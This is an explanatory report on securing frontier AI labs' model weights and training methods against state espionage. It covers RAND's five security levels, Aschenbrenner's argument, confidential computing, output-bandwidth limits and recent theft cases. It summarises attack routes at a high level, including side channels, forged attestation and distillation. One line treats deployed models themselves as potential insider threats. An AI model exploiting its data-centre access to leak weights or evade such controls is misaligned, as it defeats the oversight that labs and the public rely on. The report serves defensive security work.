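# Does securing frontier AI labs require new infrastructure or the state?

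## What needs protecting, and what do the arguments claim?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They protect their work much as other technology companies do, with access controls, network monitoring, staff training and guarded buildings. Since 2024, several writers, research institutes and some of the labs have argued that these measures will not keep out a powerful state's intelligence service. They propose new hardware, a new kind of data centre, help from government, or some mixture of these.

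The two best-known statements of the case date from 2024. OpenAI posted the first, a short technical statement called *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, on 3 May. The second is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay predicting a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than any human. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control such systems. According to Aalborg University, OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded an investment fund focused on AI.

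### Weights and methods

An AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights. After training, the weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and chips. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

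Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how for training better models, such as a way of cleaning data, a change to the training procedure, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. RAND calls them "algorithmic insights" and published a separate study of them, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

The weights of frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024. Copying a single terabyte out of a building at one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days, which gives the owner some chance of noticing. Most people who work with the weights also don't need to read the whole file, so a lab can make them use an interface that is hard to copy from. Methods are harder to protect. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences that an engineer can memorize. Experts at a workshop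 that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Labs also have to share methods internally because researchers and engineers need to know them to apply them.

The two thefts also differ in what the thief gains. Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, whereas a stolen method provides no model but can improve every one the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a lab with two years of unpublished methods could match a rival without them using an eighth of the computing power. A thief still needs chips, data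 and engineers to use a stolen method, so the same secret could help one thief a great deal and another very little.

### The five security levels

Most writers in this debate measure security on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

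| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million. Insiders have less money but already have access |
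| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hackers | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with access that the state has built up over decades |

From SL4 to SL5, the attackers' budget grows a hundredfold, and their expertise is assumed to be years ahead of anything public. The thousand attackers include hackers, people who recruit spies, and people who break into buildings. RAND estimated that the top states can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while only a handful of targets ever attract an SL5-type operation.

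RAND also defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop all or most of its class of attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The scale does not specify which level a lab should reach, and different levels can apply within one company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the scale separately to methods, and they allow that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

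### The argument from military power

Aschenbrenner is concerned with the SL5 attacker, and above all with China. He does not number his premises, but they can be set in order:

1. AI will decide military power. In a companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest people) could matter as much as the technological lead of the American coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 tanks against more than 3,000.
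2. A stolen file cancels the lead. The case that worries him most is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models begin to speed up their own improvement. China could then start the same process at once, however far behind it had been.
3. Methods need protection years before weights do. Stealing GPT-4 did little for China without the recipe behind it, he thought, but the labs were already working out the methods for much stronger systems. He valued those secrets at ten to a hundred times more computing power. American export controls on chips, by comparison, raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.
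4. Secure infrastructure takes years to build, because it needs new hardware, a different design of computing cluster, and several rounds of trial and correction.
5. So the work must start now.

The last step in the argument is that if theft becomes disastrous at time T and the defences take L years to build, the work has to begin by T − L. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered it a real possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was three or four years away, and he expected weight security to need many years. On those figures, the time to start had already come. He thought the theft of methods was already disastrous, and he forecast a date for the resulting loss, which the next section checks.

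This subtraction does not depend on the first premise. Someone who doubts that AI will settle wars, but expects a stolen model to do serious harm by 2029, can use a different T and still conclude that construction should begin soon. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) reason in roughly this way in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft standard, produced by a non-profit task force with members from the labs, deals first with buildings, hardware procurement and anything else a lab cannot add at short notice, so that labs keep the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

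The second and third premises are more open to challenge. The usefulness of a stolen AI researcher depends on how many copies the thief can run, which depends on chips and electricity. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this but replies that China can probably make enough adequate chips and will build power stations faster than the United States. He may be right, but this means that stealing the file cancels the lead only if the thief is already close in hardware. Methods are valuable until somebody else finds them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some give an edge of only weeks and others of years. Aschenbrenner expected long leads because the best labs had stopped publishing.

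### The graphite analogy

Aschenbrenner supports the case for secrecy with a story from the Second World War. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite would work. Leo Szilard, who had been urging his fellow physicists to keep their work secret, pressed him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but then agreed. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite himself in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons. He had no American figures to check his result against. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and Aschenbrenner says this mistake doomed the German bomb.

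Histories have long told it this way. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, Bothe's supposed error was to put the diffusion length (roughly, how far a neutron gets before the graphite absorbs it) at about 35 centimetres, when the correct value was about 50.

Researchers led by Patrick Park of Princeton University now dispute it. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), they compared the American and German graphites and concluded that Bothe was right about the material he had, which contained too much boron, a strong neutron absorber. According to a summary by EPJ, which published the journal version, Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging. Graphite became usable for the Americans because a petroleum coke with exceptionally little boron was found in Pennsylvania later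 that year.

If Park and his colleagues are right, Germany could not have built a working reactor from Fermi's numbers alone. German physicists might have learned from them that purer graphite was worth looking for, so Szilard's campaign was not necessarily pointless. But the episode no longer shows that one withheld result decided the race. It better supports the point about chips and stolen recipes, that a rival who learns the method still needs the material.

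None of the five premises rests on the graphite story, so Aschenbrenner's argument loses an illustration here and not a step.

### The argument from availability

OpenAI argues from how people use weights, without appealing to war or superintelligence. Other very valuable software secrets can stay offline. For instance, a root certificate authority holds a signing key that many websites' identity checks ultimately depend on. It can keep that key permanently off the internet, in special hardware under guard. It can also split the key by Shamir's secret sharing, a scheme that divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing. Cryptocurrency owners can store their keys in a "cold wallet", which has no network connection. Keeping these secrets offline works because their owners need them only occasionally.

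Weights are useful to society almost entirely while they are online. ChatGPT needs them loaded on a machine to answer each question, and researchers need them on their own machines to build the next model. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them before using them, and an intruder who controls that computer may be able to copy them. OpenAI grants that small security chips keep some secrets both online and fairly safe. But those chips can carry out only a limited range of operations, such as those on cryptographic keys, and cannot run a large model. OpenAI therefore argues that the protection has to extend into the AI processors themselves, which is the first of six measures it proposes.

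RAND met the same obstacle. Its SL5 benchmark calls for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use. For those copies, RAND could only recommend more research.

One part of OpenAI's premise has weakened since 2024. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as labs come close to automating AI research, more of their best models' value will come from internal use and less from customers. A model used only internally doesn't need a public connection, so the draft standard puts such models on a network with no outside link. Customers then have no route to the weights, but researchers, whether people or AI models, still do. The weights also still have to sit decrypted on running machines all day, so a lab can't lock them away like a cold wallet.

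### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI both say that present security is inadequate and that major changes are needed. Their arguments involve at least three separate claims: that ordinary company security falls short, that adequate security needs new infrastructure, and that it needs the state. None of these follows from the one before. A lab could conceivably make itself secure enough without new hardware by vetting its staff more strictly and giving fewer people access. Chip makers and labs could design new hardware without government involvement. And a lab might need the state for something other than infrastructure, such as background checks that draw on intelligence files.

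| Source | Ordinary security falls short? | New infrastructure? | The state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In part: existing controls can be robust, but do not give maximum protection | Yes | Collaboration with government, alongside industry and researchers |
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, against an all-out state effort; companies could probably resist routine economic espionage | Yes | Yes, as a necessity |
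| RAND | Yes, at SL5 | Yes, including devices still to be developed | Likely, in the form of assistance |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, on methods | Yes, at the top two levels | Yes, isolated and shielded facilities | Possibly, for some measures |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Yes, at SL5 | Yes | Undecided, above all on vetting staff |

The sources largely agree in the middle column but very little in the last. In its text, OpenAI names government as one of several partners but does not ask the state to run, guard or own a lab. Aschenbrenner writes that security against a full Chinese effort "will only be possible with government help", and he reports one expert's view that making theft very unlikely would take something close to a government project. Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, has since called for a national sprint in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*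 to bring American AI systems up to that level.

The answer may also differ between weights and methods. New chips and sealed data centres protect weights, which are stored in a file, but do much less to stop an engineer who knows the methods from taking a job abroad. To guard against that, a lab can use vetting, strict limits on who knows what, and the threat of legal punishment, and a state can vet and punish in ways that a company cannot. One could consistently hold that weights mainly need new infrastructure while methods mainly need the state.

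## Would ordinary company security be enough?

Ordinary company security means what a well-run technology firm can buy or organise for itself: prompt software updates, strong logins, guarded buildings, outside testers and some monitoring of its own staff. On RAND's scale of security levels, that covers SL1 to roughly SL3. The best-known evidence that it won't stop a state is RAND's 2024 report, which relies mostly on expert judgement.

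### What RAND's experts said

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, prominent people from the security industry, AI experts who used to work at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from cracking passwords to bribing staff, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and a military takeover of the building. RAND normally included a vector only if its real-world use was documented, but it accepted some on the experts' word, for instance when several testified that states had secretly used a method.

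The experts helped RAND score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each of the five classes of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could succeed using the vector against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to crime syndicates and insiders but more than 1 for state-level attackers, so RAND considered them likely to be feasible only for states. A company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to defend against these eight vectors.

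The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and about conventional hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed much more about side-channel spying and about whether states can exploit many software flaws that nobody else knows about. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

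The experts disagreed most about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, labs can protect their weights without new infrastructure or state help. If the second is right, even those won't be enough. The proposals from OpenAI and Aschenbrenner make sense only if the truth lies between these views. RAND reports the range of opinion but not how many experts held each view.

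The list of vectors is fairly reliable because most of it is based on real attacks. The scores are less reliable, since most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The scores also assume a victim with SL1 defences, so they don't measure how often a state would get through SL3. The eight state-only vectors show that states have extra tools, but not how often states would need them.

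Each score also covers one operation, and a determined state can try again. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Much of the relevant evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. That is a good reason to take their judgement seriously, but it also means outsiders can't check it.

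### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish a rating on RAND's scale. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps the most secure of them, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, gave a rough estimate in her 2025 talk *Security*, based on her personal impression from dealing with the companies. She thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which RAND's SL2 benchmark rules out, so some labs had apparently not finished even that level.

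Security planners now also treat the models themselves as a possible insider threat, because a model running inside a data centre already has access that an outside attacker lacks.

The most concrete evidence as of 2026 comes from two criminal cases. In one, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. The files concerned the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, so they were closer to methods than to model weights.

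A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

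Aschenbrenner had cited Ding's arrest as an example of Chinese industrial espionage and "probably just the tip of the iceberg". The court's findings fit an engineer stealing for his own business better than a state operation. They still reflect poorly on Google's security, because the uploads went on for about eleven months even though the judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Companies can already buy software that detects or blocks sensitive files leaving a network, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at level 3 of their scale for methods.

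The second case involves OpenAI, and the allegations are unproven. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). The FBI arrested an engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room. Prosecutors allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*) and that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

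RAND's SL3 includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, so here too a company could take the relevant precaution by itself. If the prosecutors are right that a foreign government was involved, the case also shows that states don't always need their special tools, since an employee with a badge and a small recorder may be enough.

### What good practice would and would not have stopped

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) argues that most major intrusions of the past came from basic lapses, such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins that need only a password. RAND describes a similar failure at LastPass, which stores customers' passwords. The attackers got in through an employee's home computer, using a flaw that could have been fixed more than two years earlier.

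Other attacks can succeed even against a careful company. In one operation, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, itself a security firm. Installing updates promptly does not protect against a flaw the manufacturer has not yet discovered. It also does little to stop an employee who misuses legitimate access for money or under threat.

The public record probably makes ordinary security look better than it is, because clumsy thieves are easier to catch. According to RAND, most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years. The known cases therefore support only the claim that good company practice would have prevented much of the damage so far. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop a patient state that has made a lab its top priority. RAND also counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model's weights, citing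 news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither is known to have been a theft by a state.

### Why methods are harder to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to repeat RAND's exercise for methods and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to methods, including former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, and elicitation, which means steering a conversation so that the other person reveals information.

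A method is short and widely shared, and it often exists in several places. The same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and an attacker needs only one of these. AI tools make this worse, because a coding assistant with wide access to a company's files may show a researcher material from a project they have no permission to see. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product's behaviour.

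The experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning the recruiting, pressuring and questioning of people. They thought even amateurs could use several other routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The scoring was cruder than in 2024, because experts answered yes or no for each route and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would probably succeed.

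The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At level 2, staff are simply in the habit of telling colleagues only what they need to know. Level 3 adds formal compartments, document labels, a ban on personal devices for research, and monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company can probably do all this and still be recognisably a company. Level 4 also restricts employees' private lives, limiting foreign travel and requiring them to report relationships. Experts from cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth their cost, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential.

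Short secrets don't always leak, and Aschenbrenner himself gives the best example. Quantitative trading firms make money from methods that their rivals don't know. Several people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could eliminate almost all of their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their edge without state help. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, whereas thousands across the labs had access to the most important secrets.

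The example is second-hand, but it is some evidence against fatalism about keeping secrets. A company can apparently keep a valuable idea from its competitors for a useful length of time if it limits who knows it. Aschenbrenner claims no more than that. Trading firms mostly have to worry about each other, so we can't infer from their success how they would fare against an intelligence service.

### Did the breakthroughs leak?

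In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs on the way to artificial general intelligence to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026. The two criminal cases do not confirm the forecast. Ding took his files before Aschenbrenner made it, and the court found no adequate proof that he meant to help the Chinese state. The OpenAI case came after the deadline and involves a different country. The forecast has not come true on the public record, but a successful secret theft would leave the same record, so this is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

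The progress of Chinese labs offers a less direct test. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He thought China would be stuck without the new American methods once it ran out of fresh text to train on. But Lohn testified in April 2026 that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, came close to the American frontier in July.

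Theft could explain a gap that small, but so could several other things.

| Route | What the Chinese lab does | Would tighter security at American labs stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copies weights, code or documents | Yes, if it is good enough |
| Hiring | Recruits people who know the methods | Partly, by limiting what each person knows |
| Publication | Reads papers and studies openly released models | No, unless labs also stop publishing |
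| Independent discovery | Solves the same problem itself | No |
| Distillation | Trains its model on an American model's answers | Weight security does not; limits on queries may slow it |
| Buying data | Buys specialised training data from American suppliers | No |

The clearest example is the reasoning model, which learns through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem before it answers. Reinforcement learning was among the methods that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with a paper describing how it had used reinforcement learning to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once o1 was on sale, any competent lab knew that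 the approach worked and could start looking for its own version. DeepSeek may therefore not have needed a stolen hint, though this doesn't rule out that it had one.

When a rival gains expertise by hiring researchers or buying data, there is no break-in for company security to detect. Lohn describes Chinese programmes that attract AI researchers with rewards, and others that use coercion. Dagher reports that American companies that build specialised training data for AI labs also sell such data to Chinese labs.

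Distillation is harder to classify. The copying lab sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. It never touches the weights, and it can look like an ordinary customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, have all accused Chinese developers of doing this, according to Lohn, who adds that it is unclear whether American computer-crime, copyright or economic-espionage law forbids it. Anthropic tried a technical defence, a routine meant to poison models trained to copy its product. The routine became public when some of the company's code leaked in the spring of 2026.

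A lab that sells answers to millions of people cannot close this route completely. It can limit how much one account may ask, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes such limits. But RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that nobody knew how well defences of this kind would work.

### What weight security buys when rivals are months behind

If Chinese labs trail by six months, a thief who steals the best American model today gains roughly what Chinese labs would have had in six months anyway. On this simple view, even perfect security for model weights delays a rival by no more than the existing gap. The same holds for criminals and terrorists if Chinese labs keep releasing their weights, because anyone could download a comparable model six months later.

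The delay could still be very valuable. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, in which case a six-month gap is well worth defending. People who expect AI's effects to build up gradually will value the delay less. Thiergart also gives a reason for security that doesn't depend on the gap. As models begin to automate AI research, a rival that has caught up has more to gain from sabotaging an American lab, and much of the security that protects against theft also protects against sabotage.

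The six-month figure also compares only publicly available models. A lab may hold a stronger unreleased model, which outsiders cannot distil because they cannot query it. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release. Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. Companies with such models also hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them even more attractive targets.

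Weight security therefore matters most for unreleased models. For a model already on sale, the value of weight security depends partly on how easily others can distill the model, which means training their own model on its answers. If labs can make distillation harder, Chinese developers may fall further behind, and stolen weights would then save them more than six months.

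## What new hardware and data centres are proposed, and would they work?

In its 2024 statement, OpenAI proposed six measures:

1. trusted computing for AI accelerators, the specialised processors (mostly GPUs) that run AI models
2. guarantees that sensitive networks stay isolated, and that customers of the same cloud provider cannot reach each other's data
3. better operational and physical security for data centres, from two-person rules to remote switches that wipe the data after a break-in
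4. audits and compliance programmes designed for AI
5. the use of AI in cyber defence
6. overlapping controls, in case one fails, and research on how to defeat them

Most of these proposals extend what large companies already do. The first would change the chips themselves. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting model weights.

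### Keeping the weights inside the chip

While a model runs, its decrypted weights sit in memory, where the operating system can read them. So can the hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one server. Confidential computing closes off part of the processor and its memory from all this other software. In the version OpenAI hopes for, it would work like this:

1. When the GPU starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is attestation.
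2. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. Only if both are right does it release the key to the weights. NVIDIA describes the same order for its own products.
3. The weights travel to the GPU in encrypted form, and the GPU decrypts them inside the closed-off area.
4. The GPU runs the model and encrypts whatever leaves the chip, including data for neighbouring GPUs and the answer to the user.

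A lab could also encrypt the weights for one particular group of GPUs, which would make a stolen copy useless on any other chip.

This would greatly improve protection against remote hackers. An intruder who controls the operating system would get only encrypted data, and so would a cloud engineer with an administrator's password. But attestation shows only which code is running, and that code may be unsafe. After reviewing a confidential computing system that Meta built for WhatsApp, the security firm Trail of Bits warned that changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. Confidential computing also does not protect against distillation or a researcher who remembers a method.

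OpenAI wrote that the technology's success was "far from given", because confidential computing on ordinary processors had already shown flaws. Aschenbrenner warned that attackers regularly defeat hardware encryption through side channels, such as timing or electromagnetic emissions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, cites published electromagnetic and cache-based side-channel attacks on NVIDIA GPUs. These attacks usually assume that the attacker already has direct access to the GPU.

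### What the chips can do so far

According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer confidential computing, which became generally available in 2024. The H100 restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt it, and it does not support confidential computing for large-scale training. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the traffic between GPUs. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that encrypts every connection inside it.

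Other chip makers were behind NVIDIA at the start of 2026. AMD's GPUs had no closed-off area of their own and relied on the CPU's, and Amazon's AI chips had no comparable memory encryption. Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework listed confidential computing on TPUs, Google's own chips, as part of its highest security level. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support it. Anthropic, for one, uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, so a thief can target the least secure. Anthropic could keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, but it would then have fewer chips to run them on.

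Slowness used to be an obvious objection to confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for a confidential computing company, ran each task on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs, first with the protection on and then with it off.

Running a model became 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with the default configuration. Training slowed by 10–13% in most tests. The delay came from encrypting the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, at about 12 microseconds each, and the data that the GPUs exchange. The calculations themselves took no longer. Engineers can bundle a step's commands, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in one synthetic test. But they cannot avoid encrypting the data exchanged between GPUs, and training requires many such exchanges.

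These results largely answer the objection for running models, but they apply less to training a frontier model, which takes many servers. With the protection on, GPUs in different servers cannot communicate directly and must send data through both servers' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance or test whether the protection can withstand an attack.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

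Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did test that in *TEE.fail*. They extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that still had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. With these keys they could forge attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running software with no protection. In the sequence above, a lab's key server could then give an unprotected machine the key to the weights.

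The attack requires control of the operating system and a device installed inside the machine. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such a set-up. WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks from 2025, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

The weakness is in the CPUs, but it also affects NVIDIA's GPUs because their protection partly depends on the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues note that this is still true of Blackwell. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its product is meant to withstand. RAND's conditions for SL4, as elsiejang1 summarises them, include protection against physical attack, so current products do not meet them.

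A lab with its own guarded data centre is safer than these results might suggest. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attacker has to install something in the machine, which is harder in a tightly guarded building. Chuang and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of processors known to be in secure places and releasing secrets only to those. Both defences depend on the people who work in the building, and an SL5 attacker can try to recruit them. Confidential computing therefore mainly shrinks the group who could steal the weights, from anyone who can take over the software to those who can also reach the hardware.

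Apple goes further with the servers it uses for private AI processing. It X-rays the circuit boards during manufacture and later checks a sample of the installed machines for changes. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection built into the chip, covering every part that holds unencrypted data.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A simpler defence is to limit outgoing bandwidth so that even an intruder who gets in can't copy the weights out quickly. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes), copying them at 1 gigabit per second (125 million bytes per second) takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes 20 million seconds, or 231 days.

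But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits, and that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of the model at 4 bits takes only 125 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (2 TB) | A quarter of the weights at 4 bits (125 GB) |
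|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 14 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | about 570 years | about 36 years |

The last row is one of RAND's own examples, for a server where researchers can run any code. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, and to keep total output below about 1% of the weights a year. That limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND also suggests a possible quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One dishonest researcher would need more than ten years to take out 125 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two and a half months.

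RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The two groups may have had different systems in mind. A researcher who needs a few charts and test scores can work within a tight limit, but a service with millions of users has to send out a great deal of text.

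By a rough calculation, separate limits on each server's output would work better than a single limit for all of them. In Asad and Grunseid's busiest test, one eight-GPU server produced about 5,700 tokens a second, or some 23 kilobytes of text at four bytes per token. A thousand such servers would send out 23 megabytes a second. If a thief could disguise the weights as answers, a single limit high enough for all that text would also let 2 terabytes through in about a day. With separate limits, a thief who controlled only one server would need nearly three years.

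Thiergart and colleagues also support the limit and make it central to their draft standard. They want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. To leave room for useful output, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary. They have not yet chosen a figure for the limit. The approach also depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, so it cannot protect methods, which are short enough to leave without exceeding the limit.

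### Two designs for a whole facility

The draft standard covers a lab's most sensitive research as well as its data centres. It prescribes an isolated network containing "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the protected weights. Staff cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines. The buildings follow US government rules for SCIFs, with shielding against radio leaks, no wireless devices and interlocking double doors.

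Labs may find it hardest to accept the rule that each enclave must fit in a single facility and have no direct network link to another enclave. Any transfer above the output limit must be carried on encrypted physical media, such as disks. A lab that trains one model at several sites has to exchange updates to keep the copies synchronized. If an update were as big as the 2-terabyte file, sending it at 100 kilobytes per second would take 231 days, so sending disks by courier would be far quicker.

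Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning in which sites exchange data once a day by courier, but they call this speculative and acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough. Without safe links, a lab would have to fit its largest training runs into one place or find a way to train with far less communication.

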